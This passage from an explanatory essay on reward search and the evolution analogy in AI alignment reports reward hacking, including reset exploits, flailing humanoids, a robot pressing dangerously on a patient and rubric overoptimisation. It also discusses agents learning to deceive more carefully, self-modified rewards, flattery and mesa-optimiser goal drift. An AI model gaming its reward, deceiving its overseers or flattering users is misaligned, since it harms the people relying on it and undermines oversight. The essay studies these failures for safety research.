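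Adding a new action did far more damage. In Metoyer's rewards, each event reduces one of four internal "needs", and the agent receives reward as the needs fall. With the CMA-ES reward, the total for an episode cannot exceed about 0.64. Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero without penalty. An agent that takes this action at the start collects the whole 0.64 and then earns nothing more for picking up the key or opening the door. The score on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents that had only the task's own reward. The search could not have selected against this weakness because the action did not exist in its environments.

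*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which objectives are compatible with the reward in the training environment and plans cautiously in new environments. A similar agent could treat a reward found by search as possibly unreliable wherever the search had no data.

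### A flawed outer objective

The outer objective can itself be a poor measure of what people want. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes Karl Sims's early attempt to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims scored them on forward motion, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forwards. According to Lehman, researchers usually respond to such results by patching the measure and trying again. They seldom report the failed attempts, so the published record probably understates how common such failures are.

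Searches by language models have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested several such searches on simulated humanoids, using the reward supplied with each benchmark as the score. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine reached more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well. A policy could therefore easily score well on the benchmark's reward without walking or crawling properly.

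In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The human study had only two raters, who had both co-written the paper, but people are unlikely to disagree much about these examples.

A new set of training runs exposes a candidate reward function that scored well by luck, but not one that exploits an error in the objective, because the error is present in every run. If candidates differ in both their real quality and how much the objective overrates them, a search that tries more candidates will tend to select one that is both better and more overrated. As real improvements become harder to find, further gains in score may come mostly from the error.

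Something similar happens when a single agent trains for a long time on a flawed reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with a grading rubric as the reward. A separate, more trusted score rose to a peak of 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the rubric's score kept climbing to 72%. In *CriticHack* (2026), the problem was harder to notice because robots trained on a flawed visual reward succeeded more often even as they handled the wrong object more often.

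Neither of these experiments searched over rewards, so they support the general mechanism but not the claim that stronger reward searches exploit their objectives more. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts this greater exploitation unless the objective or the feedback includes natural behaviour, but it did not test the prediction.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

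J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is a policy's expected total under the true reward and J₂ its expected total under the proxy.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it, because any choice this proxy ranks higher is at least as good for the owner.

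The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, or one never changes, some small adjustment to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best are considered, because they leave room for such adjustments.

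For any finite set of policies, at least one non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward but cannot be gamed. To identify such a proxy, a designer needs to know how the true reward ranks those policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if they conflict only over policies that no learner would ever find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

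In a reward search, almost every candidate is hackable relative to the outer objective, in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The search can still choose well because it tests the policies that its learner reaches. A stronger learner later trained on the chosen reward may reach policies that the search never tested. The search also cannot detect a gap between the outer objective and what people want, because it judges candidates only by the outer objective.

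### Remedies and their limits

Fresh training runs are the simplest protection against choosing a reward that scored well by luck. In Metoyer's experiment, retesting the six finalists took 120 of the 1,560 runs in the search stage. Choosing a winner from the retest introduces a little luck again, so a fair estimate of the winner's performance needs a third set of runs, which Metoyer also used. But if the learner, the environments and the objective stay the same, new runs cannot reveal a problem with any of them.

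Held-out environments can show whether a reward still works elsewhere if they include the change that matters. Metoyer's CMA-ES reward did better on the new task than the random one, but still failed when the reset action appeared. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search itself. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program chooses the test environments. Simulated designers found better rewards with its choices than with random environments or ones that looked difficult. In one useful environment, the simulated self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars. The program can still only choose from environments that someone has made available.

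A search can also score each candidate with several learners. Using four learners takes four times as much training, and the result is a compromise that may suit none of them perfectly, which loses part of the benefit of fitting a reward to one agent's limits. Booth and colleagues suggest that tuning the reward and the learner together may work better than fixing the reward first, but the search would then have to be repeated whenever the learner changed. To compare algorithms fairly, they advise researchers to define two rewards, one to measure performance on the task and one as an adjustable setting of the learner.

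Human review is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses a bad objective. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote rewards for a racing game, where the goal was to win while driving fairly. A vision model picked the best agent in each round, and a person commented on it. All ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, compared with three of ten when a language model gave the comments instead. However, the person was one of the researchers, and the limits are themselves proxies for fair driving.

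Reviewers can also miss problems that video doesn't show clearly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people watched videos and rated how fully a robot completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for assistive tasks such as scratching, where the force on the patient's arm matters and is hard to see. The raters also agreed less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether the robot had completed the task. Models can have the same difficulty. In the racing study, the vision model agreed with people 74% of the time when it had both driving data and video, but only 63% with video alone.

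The remaining approach is to design the added reward so that it cannot change which policy is best. Lidayan and colleagues apply their history-based shaping to curiosity bonuses, which often reward an agent for seeing things it failed to predict. Such an agent may stand forever in front of a television that shows random pictures. If the bonus instead depends on a bounded potential that never decreases, watching television cannot yield reward indefinitely. They also prove that when an outer loop searches for a learning algorithm, adding a history-based shaping term to each algorithm's score does not change which algorithm is best.

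Earlier methods of this kind can make learning too slow. Some take back all the added reward at the end of an episode, and others fade it out during training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several of these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, and none did better than an ordinary exploration bonus. Their own method, which did better, changes the bonus only when it would otherwise make the agent prefer an action that isn't best for the task. The guarantee that the bonus won't change which action is best assumes that the program knows the true value of each action, but in practice it has to estimate those values as it learns.

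If the task reward is wrong, these methods preserve the wrong optimum. Even when the optimum is correct, an agent may not reach it. In an earlier experiment, Metoyer gave agents a hand-designed reward and an easy action that reset their needs. Solving the task was still the best policy under this reward, but the agents learned to use the reset action and stopped solving the task.

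## What the evolutionary analogy says about AI systems

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people want food, sex and status, and many have few children or none. Some AI researchers read this as a warning that a system trained for one goal may come to want another. ("Want" is shorthand here for whatever a system's choices consistently aim at.) Others consider the comparison misleading. Part of the disagreement arises because people match evolution to AI development in two different ways:

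| In nature | Evolution as training | Evolution as reward designer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | The people or the search that choose the reward function |
| Reproductive success | The training reward | The outer objective |
| Inborn rewards, such as the taste of food | Goals inside the trained system | The training reward |
| A lifetime of learning | Use of the system after training | Training |
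| What an adult wants | Goals inside the trained system | What the trained system wants |

In the middle column, the developers' reward corresponds to reproductive success. In the right-hand column, it corresponds to hunger and pain.

### Evolution as training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats evolution as a training process and a person as the trained model. It focuses on models that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search through possible plans or actions for those that score highest on an internal objective. A neural network that plans would be an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

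Such a network has an objective of its own, O_mesa, which may differ from the objective used in training, O_base. If θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, then in slightly simplified notation:

θ∗ = arg max over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)],  where π_θ = arg max over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores on O_base. It affects the internal objective, O_mesa, only through that behaviour, so different internal objectives can score equally well. In an example from the paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

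Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a proxy might have an advantage. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. Evolution has in effect done part of the computation in advance, so the brain can plan better. A dislike of pain also takes less genetic information to specify. Early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses, so a desire to spread genes would have required an inborn model of what genes are. The economists' models of selection assume a similar lack of information.

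The evolutionary analogy applies to AI only in part. A language model can learn from text how developers train such models, whereas early humans had no way to learn about genes. Another difference, which Hubinger and colleagues point out, is that evolution shapes the brain indirectly through DNA, while deep learning adjusts a network's weights directly. They call evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect the comparison to withstand intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that a search can produce an optimiser whose goals differ from the search's objective, but not how often this happens.

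### Two gaps between the objective and the agent

Comparing evolution to a reward designer comes closer to describing reward search. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace artificial agents' rewards to their engineers' decisions and animals' rewards to evolution. On this view, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the result can depart from the outer objective at two points.

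The reward gap is the difference between the outer objective and the reward. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust exploits this gap if it empties its bin onto the carpet to collect the same dust again. The learning gap is the difference between the reward and what the agent learns to pursue. Suppose the dust in every training flat lay on wooden floors, and the robot learned to seek wooden floors. In a flat where the dust is in the carpets, it would go over clean wood all day and earn almost no reward.

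People show both gaps. Sex with contraception is an example of the reward gap, because it is rewarding but produces no offspring. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example of the learning gap. Many people avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding, because they do not want to become addicted. People judge a plan by learned values before they carry it out, and the reward arrives only afterwards. Some people also change the reward itself, as when a person with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This is usually good for the person, but a developer would be alarmed if an AI system altered its own reward in the same way.

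Reward search changes only the reward, so it addresses the reward gap. It also gives some evidence about the learning gap, because it scores agents after they have learned. If some test flats have dusty carpets, a reward that produces a preference for wooden floors will score badly there. But the search cannot distinguish a robot with a preference for dust from one with a preference for wooden floors if the two behave alike in every test flat.

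If evolution stands for training, contraception illustrates what Hubinger and colleagues call an inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the training objective and the model's own, but if evolution stands for the reward designer, it illustrates a badly chosen reward. Someone can therefore accept the analogy as a warning about one of these problems without accepting it as a warning about the other.

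A search can also favour a wider gap between the proxy reward and the outer objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with beliefs about how to get it. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty is such a mixture. It helped the agent there, but an agent would still receive the penalty after it no longer needed the hint.

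### Byrnes's case against the training comparison

Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that evolution is a poor model of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He defines the analogy he rejects by three criteria:

1. **Outer and inner.** People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
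2. **Outer as lead designer.** The search does most of the real design work, and people do not understand how the result functions.
3. **Inner as AGI.** The inner algorithm is intelligent without the outer one. A person can answer a hard question without first producing several generations of descendants.

Byrnes accepts that AGI may meet any two of these criteria, but doubts it will meet all three. If people design the learning algorithm and an outer search tunes its learning rate or number of layers, the search is not the lead designer. If the system has to keep learning while it thinks, as people do, the inner algorithm is not intelligent by itself.

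He prefers a comparison between the genome and computer code:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running an agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Engineers write the code, so evolution does not appear in this table. Byrnes expects them to write a learning algorithm that shares some principles with the human brain's, then add their own reward function, starting with something easy and adjusting it by trial and error. He considers it much less likely that an automated search will produce both together as one tangled system that nobody understands.

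His first reason comes from how engineers have copied nature before. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they worked by studying flight, building things and testing them, rather than by breeding generations of flying machines. Researchers on artificial photosynthesis work in much the same way, and use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place.

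A second reason is that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can process thousands of images a second and has to reflect countless details about how trucks and dogs look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so testing many of them takes a lot of compute, and they rest on a few general principles that people can understand. Byrnes points to AlphaStar, whose learning algorithm had many parts, all written by people except perhaps the values of some settings.

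He also expects a learning algorithm inside a black box to run many orders of magnitude more slowly than one that programmers understand and can optimise. Critics doubted this because developers can choose a network design that suits their hardware and let training make use of it.

The critics' better objection concerned GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had programmed a method for doing so, so training had apparently produced a learning algorithm. Byrnes acknowledged that this was true in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. The objection is stronger now, because much of what later language models can do depends on this ability.

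Byrnes says he does not know which route would be safer, and he expects difficult inner alignment problems with both.

### Why Byrnes turned to reward design

If engineers write the learning algorithm and the reward, the choice of reward matters a great deal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that reversing two numbers in the reward of a game-playing program such as AlphaZero would produce an expert at losing. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Byrnes knows of no reward that would make a highly capable agent care about people.

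A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. An agent can avoid it by being honest or by deceiving more carefully, and training may reinforce either. A search over rewards has the same problem if its outer objective counts only detected lies. Natural selection had an advantage here. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death and reproduction as a slow but reliable outer test that constrains faster learning based on less reliable signals. A poison kills whether or not anyone notices it, but an agent may be able to fool a developer's measure of honesty.

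Byrnes proposes studying the inborn rewards behind human compassion and concern for social norms, which at least sometimes make people care about others. He thinks these rewards respond partly to a person's thoughts. For example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If fear depended only on the detector, closing one's eyes would bring relief. He suggests that the brain generalises from the visible spider to the hidden one before it produces the reward signal, so the thought itself is unpleasant. Byrnes says this hypothesis about the brain needs much more experimental work.

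*Reward Function Design* also describes a conflict between the learning gap and the reward gap. If training continues until the agent's goals closely match the reward, the agent will exploit every error in the reward. Stopping earlier may prevent this, but the agent's goals will then depend on chance events in its training. Narrowing the learning gap is therefore an improvement only when the reward gap is small.

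### Reward as a force that shapes the agent

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward will generally not be the main thing trained agents want, although he expected generally intelligent ones to care about it to a lesser degree. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change to the agent's weights after an action is proportional to

R ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward that followed action a in state s. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. It appears in the rule that changes the agent, but the agent need not contain any representation of it.

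If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led the robot to notice the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has not reinforced thoughts about it. The robot might even avoid pressing the button, since further updates could make it care less about rubbish.

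Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the assumption that selecting agents for something makes them want it. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching a red door if agents are rewarded only there. On this view, a reward is better understood as a training tool than as a statement of what is good.

Reward search treats rewards in much the same way. AutoRL's winning reward for a mobile robot would describe the robot's purpose poorly, because the robot could get reward for parking near its goal, but robots trained with it mostly drove to the goal.

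The argument is weaker for other kinds of agent. In Sorg and colleagues' foraging worlds, the agent calculates the reward each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the most, so reward is literally its goal. Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy without planning from a model. He later acknowledged that a language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training could strengthen them. Some critics say the argument does not apply to people or current language models at all. Experiments, and not just an analogy with evolution, are needed to determine whether a particular system pursues reward or something that accompanied it.

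### Pope's case against using evolution as evidence

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the analogy more completely. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable and the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly human civilisation overtook biological evolution.

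Pope attributes that speed to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Death then erases nearly everything the brain has learned. Once people could pass even one part in 10,000 of their knowledge to the next generation through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by preserving learning that was previously lost, because they already put most of their computing into training the model itself. Pope thinks AI progress could still become very fast for other reasons, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research.

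In a separate argument about goals, Pope says that differences between ancestral and modern people do not show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. The evolutionary comparison treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but people alive today learned from scratch in the modern world, so they and ancestral people are the products of different training runs. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a better guide to how a trained system responds to new surroundings.

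This objection is strong against the comparison with training but weaker against the comparison with reward design, where what matters is how fresh learners behave in a new environment. Modern people inherit rewards that selection fitted to one range of environments and then learn from them in another. Metoyer's agents did the same when they learned from a reward found by search after their world had gained a new action, and the reward failed. Reward search also has the structure that Pope considers unusual in AI development. AutoRL, for instance, trained each robot controller from scratch to obtain a single score. Human evolution is therefore more relevant to reward search than to ordinary training, though it still cannot give the probability of failure in either.

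### Replies from the analogy's defenders

One reply is that Pope sets too high a standard. Historical precedents almost always differ from the new case in their mechanism, so a rule that excluded evolution for that reason would exclude most other precedents too. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution is no evidence at all, but it does not show that the evidence is strong.

Another reply, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* attributes to Byrnes, is to imagine an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. In this version, the danger comes from the lack of supervision, not from the number of generations or the ratio of inner to outer steps. Pope's argument about discarded lifetimes does not defeat this version. It also yields the more useful prediction that systems are more likely to drift from their designers' aims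 the longer they learn or reason without correction.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* presents human evolution as a case of successful alignment, because human intelligence led to far more people, a huge success by evolution's measure. It also argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, one might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other animals. Human population growth shows that imperfect proxies can serve an outer objective for a very long time. But the absence of ruins is weak evidence, because no other species seems to have come close to building a civilisation. Birth rates below replacement also suggest that the success may not last.

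In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker expects AI training to repeat the result of evolution, with the first AGI's goals bearing no resemblance to its training objective. The other replies that developers constantly train systems for specific tasks and get systems that do those tasks. Both claims can be true. For example, an agent trained to reach red doors should succeed in training whether it seeks doors or red things. Only tests in which those two goals lead to different behaviour can show which one it has.

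### A learning rule found by search

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that people, not automated search, had invented every well-known learning algorithm. That changed when Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented DiscoRL in *Nature*. DiscoRL is a reinforcement learning rule that a program discovered from the experience of many agents. Two of the researchers, Oh and Satinder Singh, had earlier worked on learned rewards.

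Ordinarily, a person writes the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to the agent. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces that formula. It starts out random, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, use the meta-network to update their policies. The program estimates how well the agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, so the search can discover what is worth predicting.

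Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and used it, unchanged, to train agents in two other collections of tasks. They discovered a second version on all 103 environments. They tested both versions on three games, including NetHack, that neither search had used. The discovered rules matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several difficult benchmarks, and the results improved with more varied environments. Some of the extra predictions concerned upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's later choices would be.

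This refutes the claim that search does not find competitive learning algorithms, but it counts only partly against the rest of Byrnes's argument. DiscoRL meets his first criterion, and its agents can learn without the outer search once the rule exists. The search also did far more than tune a few settings, since the researchers had to study the finished rule to find out what it predicted. But people still designed the agents, the meta-network's kinds of input and output, and the method for improving that network. Joel Lehman noted in *Nature* that these choices rule out truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, and that the search makes small improvements rather than finding new insights.

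Other automated methods may fit Byrnes's categories even less well. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes learning reinforcement learning algorithms from data as increasingly popular. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and revise code, found new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. The search does much of the design, but it produces a program that people can read. In the comparison between genome and code, the engineer may therefore be a language model, as it already is in systems that write rewards.

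In the formula for r∗, the search changes the reward r and keeps the learner A fixed. DiscoRL does almost the reverse, changing how A learns while each game supplies the reward. Natural selection could change both. Lehman points out that designing robust rewards for complex real-world tasks is still an unsolved problem, and that methods like DiscoRL can't tackle it because they need a reward to exist already. Reward search can automate part of that work, but it needs an outer objective. Lehman's example of the problem is language models that flatter people to get good feedback. A search that selected rewards by user approval could easily favour those that produce more flattery.
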